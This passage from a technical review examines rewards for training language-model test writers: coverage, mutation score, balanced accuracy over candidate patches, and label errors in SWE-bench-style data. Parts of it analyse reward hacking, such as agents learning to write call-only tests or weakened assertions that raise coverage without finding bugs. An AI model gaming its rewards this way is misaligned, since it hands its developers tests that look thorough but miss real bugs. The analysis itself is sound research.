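Most of the evidence consists of correlations. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Kendall's τ has the same range but uses only rankings. It is the share of pairs of test suites that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the measures rank 75% of pairs in the same order. In the studies below, a correlation is described as weak under 0.4, moderate up to 0.7 and strong above that.

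### Coverage and the number of tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five large Java systems, with 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They compared each suite's coverage with how many mutants it killed.

They calculated the mutation score in two ways. One divides the kills by all the mutants in the project. The other divides them by the mutants on lines that the suite runs, so a suite gains nothing just by running more code. These are the values of τ for line coverage when suites of all sizes are mixed together:

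| Project | Share of all mutants killed | Share of reached mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The values in the first column are high partly because a suite is unlikely to kill a mutant on a line it never runs. In HSQLDB, a database, the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code but caught few of the faults in it.

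Both columns also mix suites of 3 tests with suites of hundreds. Adding tests raises coverage and kills more mutants, so the two would correlate even if coverage were unrelated to how good the tests were. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, every correlation fell, to roughly zero for Joda Time. For Apache POI, coverage was still informative, though the correlation fell from the 0.94 in the table to between 0.46 and 0.85.

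They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage isn't evidence of a good test suite. They also doubted that test generators should try to maximise coverage.

The study measured effectiveness with mutants and did not check whether the suites found real bugs. It also treated any mutant that a project's full suite missed as equivalent, which removed up to 35% of a project's mutants. Careful tests could probably have caught some of these.

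### Mutants and real bugs

When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test that would have caught it. Just and colleagues studied 480 such changes across their 357 real bugs, comparing each test suite with and without the change. The suite with the change had a higher mutation score in 75% of cases and higher line coverage in only 46%.

In the other 54%, a coverage reward would have been zero for a test that exposed a real bug. Mutation score rose in 59% of these cases, but on average, a test that added no coverage killed only two more mutants. The study used about 230,000 mutants for 357 bugs, or roughly 640 per bug, so two extra kills would typically raise the mutation score by about 0.3 percentage points. Other differences between rollouts, such as one attempt testing an extra function, can easily outweigh a reward that small.

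For 95 of the bugs (27%), the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues thought better mutation operators could help with 32 of these. For example, one fix replaced `indexOf`, which finds the first occurrence of a character, with `lastIndexOf`, and a mutation tool could include a swap between the two.

They saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the developers had to change or rewrite an algorithm. In another case, the code tested `u * v == 0` to check whether `u` or `v` was zero. With 32-bit integers in Java, 65,536 × 65,536 wraps around to 0, so the check wrongly finds a zero. A test with ordinary numbers could kill every mutant of that line without exposing the bug.

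Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose treating the link between mutants and bugs as probabilistic. The repaired `ship_fee` shows why this is useful. If 101 tests each check the exact fee for one whole-number total from 0 to 100, only the test at 50 exposes the customer's bug. The mutant that returns 1 instead of 0 fails 51 of these tests, and only one of the 51 exposes the bug. The mutant with `total >= 51` fails only the test at 50, so any test that kills it also finds the bug, but mutation score gives the same credit for killing either mutant.

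Just and colleagues also studied 35,141 automatically generated test suites, with many suites for each bug. Of these studies, this comes closest to the comparisons that GRPO makes. To control for coverage, they counted only mutants in code that both suites in a comparison ran. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that found the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than those that didn't. A suite that found the bug scored higher than one that didn't in about 66% to 81% of pairs, depending on the program.

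However, the suites came from three quite different tools. One of them, JCrasher, only tries to make programs crash, and 0.6% of its suites detected the bug. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between good and bad tools. Differences among one agent's attempts may be harder to detect.

A study by Papadakis and colleagues was less encouraging. The correlation between mutation score and finding real bugs largely disappeared among test suites of the same size, according to Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*. The study included both developer-written and generated tests, and used Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs that began with Just and colleagues' 357.

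Both results can be right, because Just and colleagues held coverage constant but not the number of tests, and their generated suites varied greatly in size.

### Tests written by language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated both lines of research with language models. They chose 318 methods from Defects4J, each with a buggy version, a fixed version and a developers' test that exposes the bug. They gave each version to 11 models and ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 13 setups. Each setup produced one suite per version, for a total of 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

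A suite counted as finding a bug if at least one of its tests was fail-to-pass. Bad tests in the same suite didn't count against it, although they would in SWT-bench.

These are the correlations (Pearson's r) between each measure and the share of bugs found, for suites that the models wrote from the fixed code:

| Measure | All models pooled | Within one model | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 0.37 | mostly under 0.2 | 0.62 |
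| Branch coverage | 0.39 | mostly under 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.38 | mostly under 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Share of all mutants killed | 0.48 | under 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Share of reached mutants killed | 0.51 | under 0.4 | 0.49 (not significant) |

Modified condition coverage requires tests for every combination of true and false conditions in a decision. For the first two columns, Zhao and colleagues drew random groups of 100 methods and compared the groups' averages. For the last column, they averaged each setup's results over all its suites, which gave 13 data points.

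The last column supports the common practice of ranking models by average branch coverage or mutation score. If the code is correct and the aim is to catch future mistakes, either measure gives roughly the same order as ranking by bugs found. With only 13 models, though, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, and even that assumes the models are independent.

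The type of coverage mattered. Inozemtseva and Holmes had found line and branch coverage almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was 0.75 for the language models' suites. When Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to three randomly chosen tests, branch coverage still correlated with bug finding across models (0.68), while line coverage barely did (0.21).

The last column is of little help to a trainer, because GRPO compares several attempts by one model at one task, and no column does that. Each setup wrote only one suite per method from the fixed code, so the column for a single model compares different groups of methods. Its low values mean that the methods a model covers well aren't especially likely to be the ones whose bugs it finds, since a two-line method is easy to cover completely however subtle its bug is. Among eight suites for the same method, the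 one with the highest coverage might still be the best. Testing this would require many suites per method from the same model.

### Why the number of tests mattered less

The correlation between a suite's size and the share of reached mutants it killed ranged from 0.51 to 0.98 in Inozemtseva and Holmes's data, but was about 0.1 for the language models' suites. Models that wrote more tests didn't reliably find more bugs either. Fixing the number of tests at 3, 5 or 10 weakened the correlations across models only somewhat. For branch coverage, they were 0.68, 0.86 and 0.86.

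Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the test suites were built. In the older studies, researchers chose a suite size and drew that many tests from a whole project. Each test exercised some part of the project, so a larger suite almost automatically covered more code and killed more mutants. When a language model writes tests for one method, the model also determines the number of tests. It may write three for a simple method and fifteen for a complicated one, but the larger suite won't necessarily test its method any better.

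This explanation holds only while the agent has no reason to write extra tests. Training that rewards coverage or killed mutants without penalizing length gives it a reason to add tests until the score stops rising, and the number of tests could then matter again.

### When the code is already wrong

The correlations in the table come from suites that the models wrote after seeing the fixed code. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the coverage analysis with suites that the models wrote from the buggy versions, coverage correlated weakly with finding the bug in all three comparisons, including the one across models.

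In one of their examples of this, a method in the Apache Commons Lang library should report whether two pieces of text are equal, even if Java stores them in different types of object. The buggy version returns false when it compares the `String` "abc" with a `StringBuilder` that also contains "abc".

Zhao and colleagues gave the same model each version with the same kind of prompt. It wrote a test for the fixed code that expects this comparison to return true, and a test for the buggy code that expects the same comparison to return false. Both tests use exactly the input that exposes the bug, but the second passes only while the bug remains. Running more of the faulty code doesn't help reveal the bug if the model takes the expected results from that code.

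Mutation score can't solve this problem, for the same reason that it favoured the snapshot test of the buggy `ship_fee`. The harness would discard the test that expects true and keep the one that expects false, so Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for these suites.

Making the mutants from the fixed program avoids the problem, but it requires a bug with a known fix. Such bugs are scarce, and the argument for coverage and mutation score was that they don't require them. When the fix is available, the harness can also check directly whether a test is fail-to-pass.

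The models in this experiment had only code. In a bug-reproduction task, the agent also has the issue, which might have indicated that "abc" should equal "abc". Coverage could be more informative there, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

### Faults that good scores can hide

A correlation also doesn't show which faults the tests miss. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* looks for patterns in these faults. Four models, each using four prompting methods, wrote tests for 895 complicated Java functions. Of the 14,320 resulting test files, 10,329 were fit to analyse.

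The study changed the functions in specific ways and counted how often a change made an assertion fail. It used artificial changes instead of real bugs and didn't look at high-scoring suites separately, but it does show which faults a suite can miss despite a high score.

Unusual inputs are the first gap. The tests tried both values of true-or-false inputs more than 93% of the time. They tried a null value (Java's marker for a missing object) in 34.8% of the cases where the input's type allowed one, an empty text or list in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. Full branch coverage doesn't require such inputs. Consider a function that begins with this check:

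```java
if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())
```

A test with an empty string and a test with a normal string together cover both branches, but neither uses null as input. If a developer later deletes the null check, both tests still pass.

These percentages are probably somewhat low, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs. It also assumes that every input a type allows should be tested, so some of the gaps may not matter, such as a missing test for negative numbers when the function can never receive one.

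Error handling is a clearer weakness. In the study, emptying the `catch` blocks, which handle errors, made the tests fail only 10% of the time. PIT, the standard mutation tool in the comparison, made mutants for only 45.3% of the `catch` blocks and 1.4% of the statements that explicitly raise an error. A suite can therefore get a high mutation score while hardly testing error handling.

Even ordinary `if` statements look better tested than they are. Judged by PIT's mutants, the tests seemed to check 92.7% of them. The study scored them at 44.8% because it forced each condition to be always true and then always false, and gave half credit if the tests failed for only one of these changes. On the repaired `ship_fee`, the one-case test fails when every order pays for delivery but passes when every order ships free, so it would get half credit under the study's rule and full credit under a rule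 that accepts any killed mutant.

The tests also tended to check that a function returned an object without checking its contents. They detected 83% of the changes that replaced certain objects with null, but only 33% of the changes that built an object with default values instead of the right ones. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 163 changes.

### From correlation to training

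None of the correlations so far come from test suites written by a model trained to score highly. Such training changes which suites the model writes, and this can change the correlation.

Training an agent on coverage can weaken the correlation between coverage and finding bugs by changing which tests the agent writes. For `ship_fee`, the empty, one-case and full tests have line coverage of 0%, 67% and 100%, and the last two find the customer's bug. The correlation between coverage and finding the bug is about 0.94, so coverage looks like an excellent reward. But training on coverage might teach the agent to write call-only tests, which have 100% coverage and never find the bug. Adding two of them to the collection lowers the correlation to 0.21. Adding five makes it exactly zero, and adding six makes it negative. The individual tests are as good or bad as before, but the collection contains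 more tests that coverage overrates.

Using a score to choose among finished suites is less risky than training on it. If coverage and quality each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3, picking the suite with the highest coverage out of eight improves quality by about 0.43 standard deviations on average. Picking by quality itself would improve it by 1.42. The gain from coverage is modest, but selection doesn't change the model. GRPO repeats the comparison thousands of times and updates the model after each batch, so any way of raising the score without improving the tests can become more common.

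Some evidence suggests that aiming at a score needn't ruin the tests. EvoSuite, one of the test generators that Just and colleagues used, searches for tests that meet a chosen target. They ran it with three:

| Target | Average number of tests | Suites that found the bug | Bugs found by at least one suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 21 | 21.1% | 156 of 352 |
| Weak mutation | 24 | 21.8% | 158 of 352 |
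| Strong mutation | 171 | 24.1% | 152 of 350 |

Weak mutation requires only that a mutant change the program's internal state, while strong mutation requires that the test detect the change. Randoop generates tests at random, without a coverage or mutation target, and 18.0% of its suites found the bug, even though they averaged almost 7,000 tests. Suites generated for branch coverage were smaller than Randoop's and found bugs slightly more often. Targeting strong mutation produced eight times as many tests as targeting branch coverage but found no more bugs overall.

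The comparison with a language model doesn't hold for assertions. EvoSuite writes them by recording what the program does, so searching for higher coverage can't remove them. A language model writes its own assertions and can learn to weaken them. Just and colleagues also generated all these suites from the fixed code, so the expected results in the assertions were mostly correct.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* includes a small experiment in prompting language models to write tests that catch mutants. In one method, the model planned its tests before writing them. Another method added a single round of feedback, with no training, that showed the model which mutants its tests had missed. With GPT-5.4, this extra round raised the share of negative inputs tried from 43% to 62% and of empty inputs from 40% to 55%. The share of emptied `catch` blocks detected rose only from 11% to 13%, as one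 would expect if many of those blocks have no mutants to show the model. Across all four models, the share of unusable test files also rose, from 21.5% to 26.6%.

TestDecision's models did find more bugs after training on coverage, but that may be because more of their tests ran.

None of these studies tracks how many real bugs a model's tests find as it trains on coverage or mutation score. A good experiment would train four copies of one model, each on a different reward: coverage, mutation score, fail-to-pass, and writing tests that run. At regular intervals, each copy would write several test suites for the same held-out bugs, some from the fixed code and some from the buggy code. If the reward kept rising while the share of bugs found levelled off or fell, the reward would no longer be a good measure of the model's ability to find real bugs.

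The scarcity of real bugs limits this kind of check much less than it limits training. With 318 bugs and a detection rate around 30%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a drop of ten points between two checkpoints would be easy to detect. A few hundred recent bugs would be a safer choice than Defects4J, because its bugs and fixes have been public for years and a model may have memorized them.

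## Rewarding tests that separate correct fixes from wrong ones

Coverage and mutation score reward tests for qualities that should correlate with finding bugs. If a harness has several attempted fixes for the same issue, it can check whether a test passes on the correct fixes and fails on the wrong ones, which is closer to what people want from a test.

### Scoring acceptance and rejection together

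An attempted fix on which the harness tries out a test is a candidate patch, and each one has a label, correct or wrong. A test's acceptance rate is the share of correct patches on which it passes. Its rejection rate is the share of wrong patches on which it fails. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (acceptance rate + rejection rate) ÷ 2

Suppose there are four attempts to fix `ship_fee`, each of which changes only the condition for free delivery:

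- `total >= 50` is correct and matches the reference fix.
- `max(total, 50) == total` is also correct, because the larger of `total` and 50 equals `total` exactly when `total` is at least 50.
- `total == 50` is wrong, because an order of 60 would pay for delivery.
- `total > 49` is wrong, because an order of 49.99 would ship free.

| Test | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
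|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Call-only | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Always-failing | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Snapshot | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Source-text | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 |
| One-case | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Full | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |

Averaging the two rates matters when most of the patches have the same label. With one correct patch and seven wrong ones, `assert False` gives the right verdict on 87.5% of the patches, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Any test that gives every patch the same result gets 0.5, whatever the mix of correct and wrong patches.

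The one-case test also gets 0.5, because both wrong patches charge the right fee on an order of 50. The source-text test does better without running the function. So balanced accuracy alone isn't a safe reward, and it depends heavily on which patches the harness has. If both wrong patches had left the bug at 50 in place, the one-case test would have scored 1.0. The source-text test would also have scored 1.0 if both correct patches had contained the characters `>= 50`. The harness needs correct patches that differ from one another and wrong patches that go wrong in different ways.

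The rejection rate resembles a mutation score, but it uses failed repairs instead of inserted faults. Mutation testing has no equivalent of the acceptance rate, because it uses only one correct program to check that a test passes.

Other researchers have scored tests in similar ways, mostly on short programming problems. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) treats each test as a classifier and measures how often it accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a test writer to increase the probability that a correct solution scores higher on its tests than a wrong one.

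*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) rewards a test for how much its result reveals about whether a solution is correct. In one example, 8 of 16 solutions are correct. A test that all 16 pass earns zero, even though its expected result is right, while a test that only one of the wrong solutions passes earns 0.685. On the four patches above, the full test would provide one bit of information, the source-text test about 0.31 bits and the other five nothing. Information gain needs a second check, because a test that passed every wrong solution and failed every correct one would earn as much as a perfect test.

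### The ExecCritic reward

Tao and colleagues combine balanced accuracy with the fail-to-pass rule. Their test agent submits its test, command and behavior contract together. The command must name individual tests, and the harness rejects commands that run a whole file.

In the contract, the agent names the function or workflow it is testing, the input that triggers the bug, the expected behaviour and the evidence for that behaviour. It must also list another reading of the issue that it rejected and a tempting detail that it chose not to assert. For `ship_fee`, that detail might be the exact way the condition is written. The harness checks that the fields are filled in, but not whether they make sense.

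Under the instructions, the agent should also avoid over-strict tests. It may require an exact value, message or order only if the issue, the documentation or an existing test specifies it. Otherwise, it should assert the weakest property that the issue guarantees and the base state violates.

Scoring then goes as follows:

1. The harness runs each of the agent's attempts, five at most, on the base state. The first bundle that fails cleanly is final.
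2. Out of the agent's sight, the harness runs that bundle on the reference fix.
3. It also runs the bundle on up to eight different candidate patches, which the developers' own test suite has labelled correct or wrong.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Valid, but not fail-to-pass | 0 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
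| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Of the seven `ship_fee` tests, the full test earns 1.0. The source-text and one-case tests are fail-to-pass but score below 0.8 on the patches, so they earn 0.2 each. The other four aren't fail-to-pass, so they earn 0.

The steps give partial reward to tests that make a few mistakes. With four correct and four wrong patches, misjudging one patch gives a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and a reward of 0.5, while misjudging two gives 0.75 and a reward of 0.2. Mistakes on the rarer label lower balanced accuracy more. With one correct patch and seven wrong ones, a test that rejects the correct patch can't score above 0.5, but a test that accepts the correct patch and two wrong ones still scores 0.857.

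If all the patches for an issue have the same label, the harness counts the rate for the missing label as zero. Balanced accuracy then can't exceed 0.5, so every fail-to-pass test earns 0.2 and the reward is no stricter than the ordinary fail-to-pass rule. This can happen in training because the researchers required at least six patches per issue for the test agent but didn't require both labels.

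The 0.2 is partial credit, which standard GRPO could weight as heavily as full success because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Tao and colleagues subtract the group mean but omit this division. If one rollout in a group of eight receives a reward of 0.2 and the rest receive 0, its advantage is 0.175, compared with 0.875 if it receives 1.0. With the division, its advantage would be about 2.65 in both cases.

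A length rule also halves a rollout's positive reward if it took over eight more turns (model responses) than the shortest rollout at the same reward level. A perfect test that took too long therefore earns 0.5, the same as a quickly written test that misjudged one patch in eight. Since the rule only compares rollouts at the same level, a short bad attempt can't reduce the reward of a longer good one.

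### What the training achieved

The test agent is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. It first learned by imitation from 5,000 sessions in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote tests for issues in a training set called SWE-ReBench. The researchers kept a session if its test failed cleanly on the base state, whether or not the test passed with the reference fix. The agent then trained for 200 steps with GRPO, and each step used eight rollouts on each of 16 issues. As in *DAPO*, the training system discarded groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward.

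These are the shares of issues in SWE-bench Verified, the checked set of 500 Python issues, for which each model wrote a fail-to-pass test:

| Model | Fail-to-pass success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after reinforcement learning | 62.2% |
| Codex-5.3 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after imitation only | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 22.2% |

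Each model had one run per issue, so the standard error is around two percentage points and the trained agent is level with Codex-5.3. More imitation probably wouldn't have achieved this, because success rose to about 27% with 1,000 sessions, 35% with 3,000 and 39% with 5,000, but didn't improve further with 10,000.

Reinforcement learning depended on the imitation stage. When the researchers started it from the untrained model, the reward stayed low and fluctuated. They suggest that the untrained model often made invalid submissions or produced groups in which every rollout earned zero, which left GRPO with little to compare. If all issues were equally hard, an agent that succeeds 22.2% of the time would fail all eight rollouts on only about 13% of issues, too few to fully explain the result. But the model may have succeeded mainly on a minority of easy issues, and the training issues may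 have been harder than the benchmark. Either would make all-zero groups more common.

The choice of teacher mattered in an unexpected way. GPT-5.6 Sol writes better tests than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the student learned less from it:

| Teacher | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning hidden | 35.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning included | 39.6% | 62.2% |

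Tao and colleagues suggest that seeing the teacher's reasoning helps the student improve later, but they acknowledge that the comparison can't establish this because it changes both the teacher and the visibility of the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning from the DeepSeek sessions and retraining would show which of the two matters.

Training used only Python, but some of the skill carried over to other languages. The agent's success rate on issues from SWE-bench Multilingual was 66.7% in Rust, 58.3% in C++, 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. A bundle that fails to run counts as a failure, so the Java result may reflect unfamiliar build tools more than the quality of the tests.

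These figures all count fail-to-pass tests, and none measures how well the tests separate correct fixes from wrong ones. An ordinary fail-to-pass reward would also encourage fail-to-pass tests, and the researchers' comparisons don't include an agent trained on that simpler reward, so it is unknown how much the candidate patches contributed.

### What better tests do for repair

Tao and colleagues also measured whether the tests help a second agent fix bugs. This repair agent writes a fix, and the harness runs the generated test on it. If the test passes, the harness submits the fix. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output but not the test, and may revise its fix up to five times or submit it anyway. Keeping the two agents separate makes it less likely that one misreading of the issue will affect both the fix and the test.

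A repair agent can use a good test's output to see where it went wrong. In one case, the documentation tool Sphinx was splitting the type `dict(str, str)` at the comma. The agent's first fix changed an unrelated part of the program. The test's output showed the mangled text `str) name (dict(str,)` next to the expected text, and the agent then found the right file.

The resolved rate is the share of issues for which the final fix passes the developers' whole test suite. On SWE-bench Verified, it depended heavily on who wrote the tests:

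| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Developers | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Using the untrained agent's tests gave worse results than using no tests. Each loss must have begun with a correct first fix that failed the test and that the agent then revised into a wrong one. Lenient tests can't have caused the drop, because when the first fix passes, the harness submits it, just as it would without a test. For this use, rejecting a correct fix does more damage than accepting a wrong one, although balanced accuracy weights both errors equally.

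Together, the two trained agents resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. Training the repair agent added 7.1 of those points, and feedback from tests added the other 4.3. The full system also uses more compute because it writes a test and sometimes revises the fix, but the revisions were short, averaging 13 extra turns.

The results in the table also hint that rewarding tests for separating correct fixes from wrong ones helped. Tests from a model with a 22.2% fail-to-pass rate lowered the untrained repair agent's score by 3.9 points, and tests from a model with an 87.8% rate raised it by 4.1. A straight line between these two results predicts a gain of about 1 point for the trained test agent, whose rate is 62.2%, but its tests raised the score by 2.9. They may be more useful than their fail-to-pass rate suggests, though a line through two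 points is weak evidence.

### Why SWE-bench Pro gained so little

SWE-bench Pro is a harder collection of issues in several languages. When GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the tests and made the repairs, in separate sessions, its tests raised the resolved rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on Pro. A much larger gain was possible on Pro, where feedback from the developers' tests raised the rate to 73.4%.

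Tao and colleagues think coverage of the required behaviour could explain this. Issues in Pro have an average of 14.43 fail-to-pass tests from the developers (median 3), compared with 3.03 (median 1) in Verified. A bundle concentrates on one behaviour, so on Pro it may leave most of the requirements untested. A fix can then pass the generated test and go straight to submission with the rest of the work undone.

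The developers' tests may also contain requirements that nobody could work out from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) used two language models to look for such tests and flagged 35% of the tasks in Pro and 23% in Verified. Feedback from the developers' tests reveals these requirements to the repair agent, but a test written from the issue can't. If this accounts for much of the gap, writing better tests won't close it.

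### Imitating developers' tests

A simpler way to train a test writer is to show it many tests that developers wrote. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 41,000 examples from 2,600 Python repositories. Each example contains an issue, the files developers changed to resolve it and the accompanying change to a test file. About 23,000 examples were short enough to train on, and the training used no reinforcement learning or reward.

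The trained model proposes 32 test patches for each issue, eight for each of four likely test files. The system discards patches that don't apply or that introduce errors such as a faulty import, then keeps those with a test that fails on the base state. It chooses the remaining patch that most resembles the others.

On SWT-bench Verified, training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 1.4% to 11.8%. Much of this gain probably came from learning the patch format, because the share of issues for which the model produced a patch that could be applied rose from 31% to 85%. The 32-billion-parameter version already produced such patches for 85% of issues before training, and that share didn't change. Its success rate rose from 9.9% to 14.1%, which is a better estimate of how much the model learned about testing.

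These scores are far below the ExecCritic agent's 62.2%, but the gap isn't evidence that imitation is the weaker method, because the models are from different generations and the ExecCritic agent can explore the repository and retry after a failed run. The fairer comparison is between the two stages of ExecCritic's own training, where reinforcement learning added 22.6 points after imitation had levelled off.

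Many repositories in the dataset had no environment for running tests, so Soni and colleagues didn't verify that all the developers' tests reproduce the bug. The model may have learned from some that don't. Developers also know the fix when they write tests, so a model that imitates their tests may learn to assert details it could only guess from the issue.

### Over-strict tests as a training signal

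For example, a user of the astronomy library Astropy complained about a confusing error message that appears when a table lacks a required column. The developers' fix lists the required columns in the message, and their test compares the whole message with an exact string. A fix that explained the problem just as clearly in other words would fail the test.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that a test like this is fair for its original purpose of protecting the project against later changes. It becomes unfair as a reward because it passes some correct fixes and fails others based on information the agent never had. Training then favours fixes that happen to match the developers' choices.

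Over-strict tests are common. Aggarwal and Hu used two models as judges, which caught 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found over-strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones, so the estimates for Verified and Pro are probably close. When the researchers relaxed the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since a relaxed test can be too lenient.

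Generated tests can do the same damage. The ExecCritic repair agent trained with one of the developers' tests for each issue. When Tao and colleagues trained it with generated tests instead, the final resolved rate was 70.9% rather than 72.6%. A correct fix then earned 1.0 or 1.5 if it passed the generated test but only 0.1 if it failed, so the agent could lose most of its reward because of a bad test it hadn't written.

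Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, try to remove over-strict assertions automatically. Their system strengthens the tests of existing benchmarks:

1. A language model sees the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests, and writes more tests.
2. The model reviews those tests for ties to the reference fix, such as exact error messages or an order that the issue doesn't require. It rewrites them to check the behaviour more generally, and the system confirms that the reference fix still passes.
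3. The system finds lines related to the fix that the tests don't run, and the model adds tests for them.
4. A model writes altered versions of the reference fix that are meant to be wrong but still pass the developers' tests. Three models then vote on whether each version is really equivalent to the reference fix. If the new tests reject an equivalent version, the model loosens them. If they accept a wrong one, it adds a test to catch it.

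The fourth step applies discrimination to writing tests and contributed much more than coverage did. The tests from the first step caught at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Loosening the tests and covering the missing lines raised this to 198, and adding the fourth step raised it to 251.

Even so, a manual review of all 500 tasks found new tests tied to the reference fix in 53 of them. The researchers repaired or removed these tests by hand. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that it is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Trainers need the second figure, because a single over-strict test might reject one unusual fix or nearly all correct fixes.

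It can also be hard to tell whether a test is too strict. One issue was a request to change how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches that didn't do so passed the developers' test, which used only a text password. Yu and colleagues count those 25 as wrong because they would fail on a password stored as a number. But the request, as they summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test is arguably too strict.

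Making tests stricter usually involves this kind of trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to a set of programming problems, which cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of 257 problems, the new tests rejected some solutions that the researchers had verified as correct. Some of those tests were too slow to run.

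### When the labels are wrong

Several correct patches should protect against over-strict tests, since a test that accepts only one way of fixing the bug will reject the other correct patches. This works only if the patches are labelled correctly. In ExecCritic, the labels come from the developers' test suite, which can itself be too strict or too lenient.

Suppose the shop's official suite contained the source-text test. It would label `max(total, 50) == total` as wrong, even though that patch works. The full test would accept it anyway, which the harness would count as a mistake:

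| Official suite | Full test | Source-text test | Test of 50 and 60 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels all four patches correctly | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Too strict: requires `>= 50` in the source | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Too lenient: checks only orders of 50 and 60 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the source-text test earns the highest reward because its verdicts match the faulty labels. The test is too strict, but it isn't penalized because the suite has labelled as wrong the one correct patch that would have exposed this. The Astropy issue would cause the same problem, because every patch with a differently worded message would count as wrong, and a generated test that guessed the exact wording would look perfect.

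In the third row, `total > 49` passes the official suite and is therefore labelled correct. The full test rightly rejects that patch and loses half its reward, while a weaker test that checks no values below the threshold gets 1.0. An agent trained on such labels learns to write tests that miss the same bugs as the official suite.

Lenient suites are common too. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench Lite and Verified had marked as passing. Some passed because the tests were too weak. For an issue about missing data in the plotting library seaborn, the official test only tried data with both coordinates missing, so a patch that failed when just one was missing still passed. Others passed because the program that reads the test logs had misread the results.

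SWE-ABS, a later system by some of the same researchers, rejected many more. Its tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, or 19.8%. A safer figure is 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or 15.2%, which leaves out rejections from the 53 tasks whose new tests had needed repair by hand.

The same rate may not apply to SWE-ReBench, where the ExecCritic agent trained, but even a 15% error rate would matter. If an issue has four patches labelled correct and each label has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 48%. A perfect test would then miss the top reward on almost half of such issues. The real share would probably be lower, because wrong labels tend to cluster on issues with weak official tests.

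Because the reward has a 0.5 step, a test that disagrees with the label of one mislabelled patch still gets half credit if at least three patches have that label. With only two, one disagreement lowers balanced accuracy to 0.75 and the reward to 0.2.

A disagreement can also help find bad labels. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests for competitive programming, notes that a test with a low acceptance rate may have exposed solutions that were wrong all along. But an over-strict test also has a low acceptance rate, so somebody has to check. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* counts a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judge it wrong and running it on a concrete input confirms the failure. For `total > 49`, that input could be an order of 49.99. This standard misses some wrong patches, but a trainer could use it to correct labels without punishing fixes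 that merely look different.

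## Credit for single tests and the size of the suite

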